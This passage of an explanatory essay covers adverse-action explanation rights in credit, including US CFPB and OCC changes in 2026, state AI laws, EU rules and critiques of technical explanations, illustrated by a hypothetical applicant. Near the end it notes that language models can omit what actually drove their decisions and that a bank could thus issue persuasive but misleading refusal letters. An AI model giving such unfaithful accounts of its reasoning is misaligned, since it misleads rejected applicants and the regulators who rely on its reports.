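The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B. The circulars interpreted a duty that already existed, so a lender that can't identify its principal reasons still can't write a lawful notice. The NCLC (2025) has advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. But the withdrawal suggests the CFPB is less interested in pursuing lenders that give vague or wrong reasons, so applicants may have to sue for themselves.

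### The end of the federal effects test

The CFPB's reversal on indirect discrimination was a larger change. Its new version of Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the new rule removes the "effects test" for disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special lending programs for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes removes the duty to give reasons.

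According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the change to the effects test follows an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that the National Urban League's lawsuit is the second against the rule.

Other laws still prohibit some indirect discrimination in lending. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act still covers many mortgages and that state laws haven't changed. It predicts that the rule will matter most for credit outside housing, including credit cards, car finance and personal loans.

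If Ana wanted a personal loan, she would therefore have some of the weakest federal protection. If she somehow learned about the gap between groups A and B, she could sue under state law where her state allows it, or ask a federal court to reject the CFPB's view of the Act. Since 2024, federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But the Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, so she might lose even if the court agreed with her reading.

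She would have a better legal claim in the EU, where a 2000 directive bans indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin in access to goods and services. But she would still need evidence to shift the burden of proof, as the workers in *Danfoss* and *Meister* did.

### What bank regulators said in November 2026

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. On November 4, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence", a term the agency took from an executive order and uses for AI in general.

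The OCC's supervisory framework creates no new requirements for banks and leaves their existing legal duties unchanged, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). However, the OCC warns that complexity and opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a violation. A bank could consider how explainable a system is when deciding how risky a particular use would be.

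Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework on November 23. The group said the OCC ignores the risk that AI will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Phillip Basil, one of the group's directors, also objected that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. In a report the week before, the group had called for independent audits and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision that involves AI.

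The first complaint is fair, because reminding banks that the law still applies doesn't help an examiner find out whether the reasons in a bank's notices are the real ones. The complaint about boards is weaker, because Morrison Foerster's summary does mention boards and senior managers, though it says only that they "may" assign responsibility and set risk limits.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already guarantees an explanation, so the call for one is less radical than it sounds. In August, Better Markets (2026) urged regulators to enforce this existing duty and reject complexity as an excuse. It also argued that statistical tests of disparate impact are often the only way to detect discrimination through proxies, and asked Congress to write them into law.

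According to a November 18 PYMNTS report, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending. Job tenure, the most respectable-sounding reason in Ana's case, comes from an employment record.

Banks have less guidance on newer kinds of AI. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the OCC revised their joint guidance on the risks of using models but excluded generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. This wouldn't affect the invented lender's formula, but it could affect a bank that used a language model to read applications. The bank would still have to give each rejected applicant a truthful reason.

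### Colorado and California

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law that would have required companies to give people the principal reasons for adverse decisions about loans, jobs, housing and other important matters. Lawmakers postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law that applies from January 1, 2027. After an adverse decision, companies will have to explain the software's role and give people a way to correct their data and ask for human review.

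California's rules on automated decisions also give businesses that already use such software until January 1, 2027 to comply. People will be able to ask how the software works and how it produced their result, and in some cases opt out. But California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks collect under federal financial privacy law, so Ana would probably get little from these rules if she applied to a bank. A rejected job applicant might get much more.

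### Comparing the rights

| Law | When it applies | What the person can learn | Timing | What they can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Software alone makes a significant decision (the right to a copy of one's data is broader) | Their data and how the software used it | Normally one month after a request | Contest the decision, complain to a regulator or sue |
| EU consumer credit directive | A credit assessment involves automated processing | The logic of the assessment and its effect on the decision | On request, with no fixed deadline in the directive | Give their view and ask for a review |
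| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A high-risk AI system contributes to a harmful decision and no other EU law gives the same right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, probably from December 2027 | Complain to the authority that enforces the Act |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit or takes other adverse action | The principal reasons | Within 30 days of a complete application, or after a request | Sue for damages |
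| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | A consumer report contributes to an adverse decision | Who supplied the report and what it contains | Notice after a credit refusal, then a free copy on request | Dispute errors |

Americans receive a notice without having to request an explanation or show that software alone made the decision, but Europeans can usually learn more if they know what to ask for. Under all five laws, people learn mainly about their own case. None of these laws would require the lender to tell Ana its refusal rates for groups A and B.

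### Does the law ask for the wrong thing?

Górski thinks that even a complete technical explanation wouldn't give consumers the information they need to protect their interests. Developers designed explanation methods to understand and improve their own models, he argues, and the raw results don't give consumers that information. Neither does a statement that the bank used AI. He calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because a bank can comply with the law on paper while telling the customer nothing useful.

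He wants courts to interpret the existing right more broadly, so that a bank has to justify its decision much as a judge would. He finds support in the consumer credit directive, which requires lenders to explain the "significance" and "effects" of automated processing as well as its logic. Under European data protection guidelines, institutions should also explain why the data are relevant and how they used them in the decision.

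A bank's software rejected a credit card application from a man with a high, regular income and a good credit record. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring in general terms but wouldn't explain why it considered him a bad risk. Berlin's data protection authority fined the bank €300,000 in 2023. According to Górski, the authority was the first to require a justification when automated processing is involved.

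Part of his evidence comes from studies in which lawyers saw the results of methods such as LIME and SHAP. Some of the results marked the passages of text that had most influenced a model, and the lawyers weren't sure how to interpret them. This supports his view that the methods don't produce the kind of argument lawyers are used to. It is weaker evidence about borrowers, who might well understand a sentence like "you would have got the loan with a longer job tenure".

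The Dun & Bradstreet ruling supports him on formulas, but only partly on explanations. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how different data would have changed the result. A company can work that out by running the model, without justifying how the model uses the data.

Górski's standard would be more useful to Ana. To justify the refusal, the lender would have to write something like "you have a short job tenure and live in D, where borrowers with short tenures default more often". She would learn that the address mattered and could ask for the evidence. She would also notice if the old address was wrong.

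A justification works only if it matches the calculation behind the decision. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the facts of a case and the output of explanation methods, with a set of logical rules to reduce errors. Language models can leave out what changed their decisions, as they did in the hiring and loan experiments, so a bank could easily produce a persuasive but misleading letter for every refusal. A regulator would need to compare a sample of letters with how the model's decisions change when someone changes the inputs.

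### Why keep a right to explanation?

Other critics doubt that individual rights can do much. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to an explanation may give people false hope, because it leaves them to police complicated systems themselves. They preferred to put more effort into designing better systems and having outside bodies check them.

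CK's case supports them, since few people would go to court for years over a €10 phone contract. An explanation of a single decision also can't reveal a gap between groups.

This argument supports audits, but it doesn't justify abolishing explanations. An audit of approval rates wouldn't find Ana's old address, but she could spot it in seconds if the law made the lender show it to her, at almost no cost to the lender. A duty to give reasons also gives lenders some incentive to find out what their models do before using them, because they may have to defend those reasons in court.

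The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) wants Congress to build on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act by creating similar standards for AI systems that the Act doesn't cover. It also suggests requiring lists of the variables that AI models use. Such a list would be less informative than an explanation, but harder to manipulate. The invented lender can choose an explanation method that keeps the address out of the reasons it gives Ana, but it couldn't truthfully leave the address off a list of the three features its model uses.
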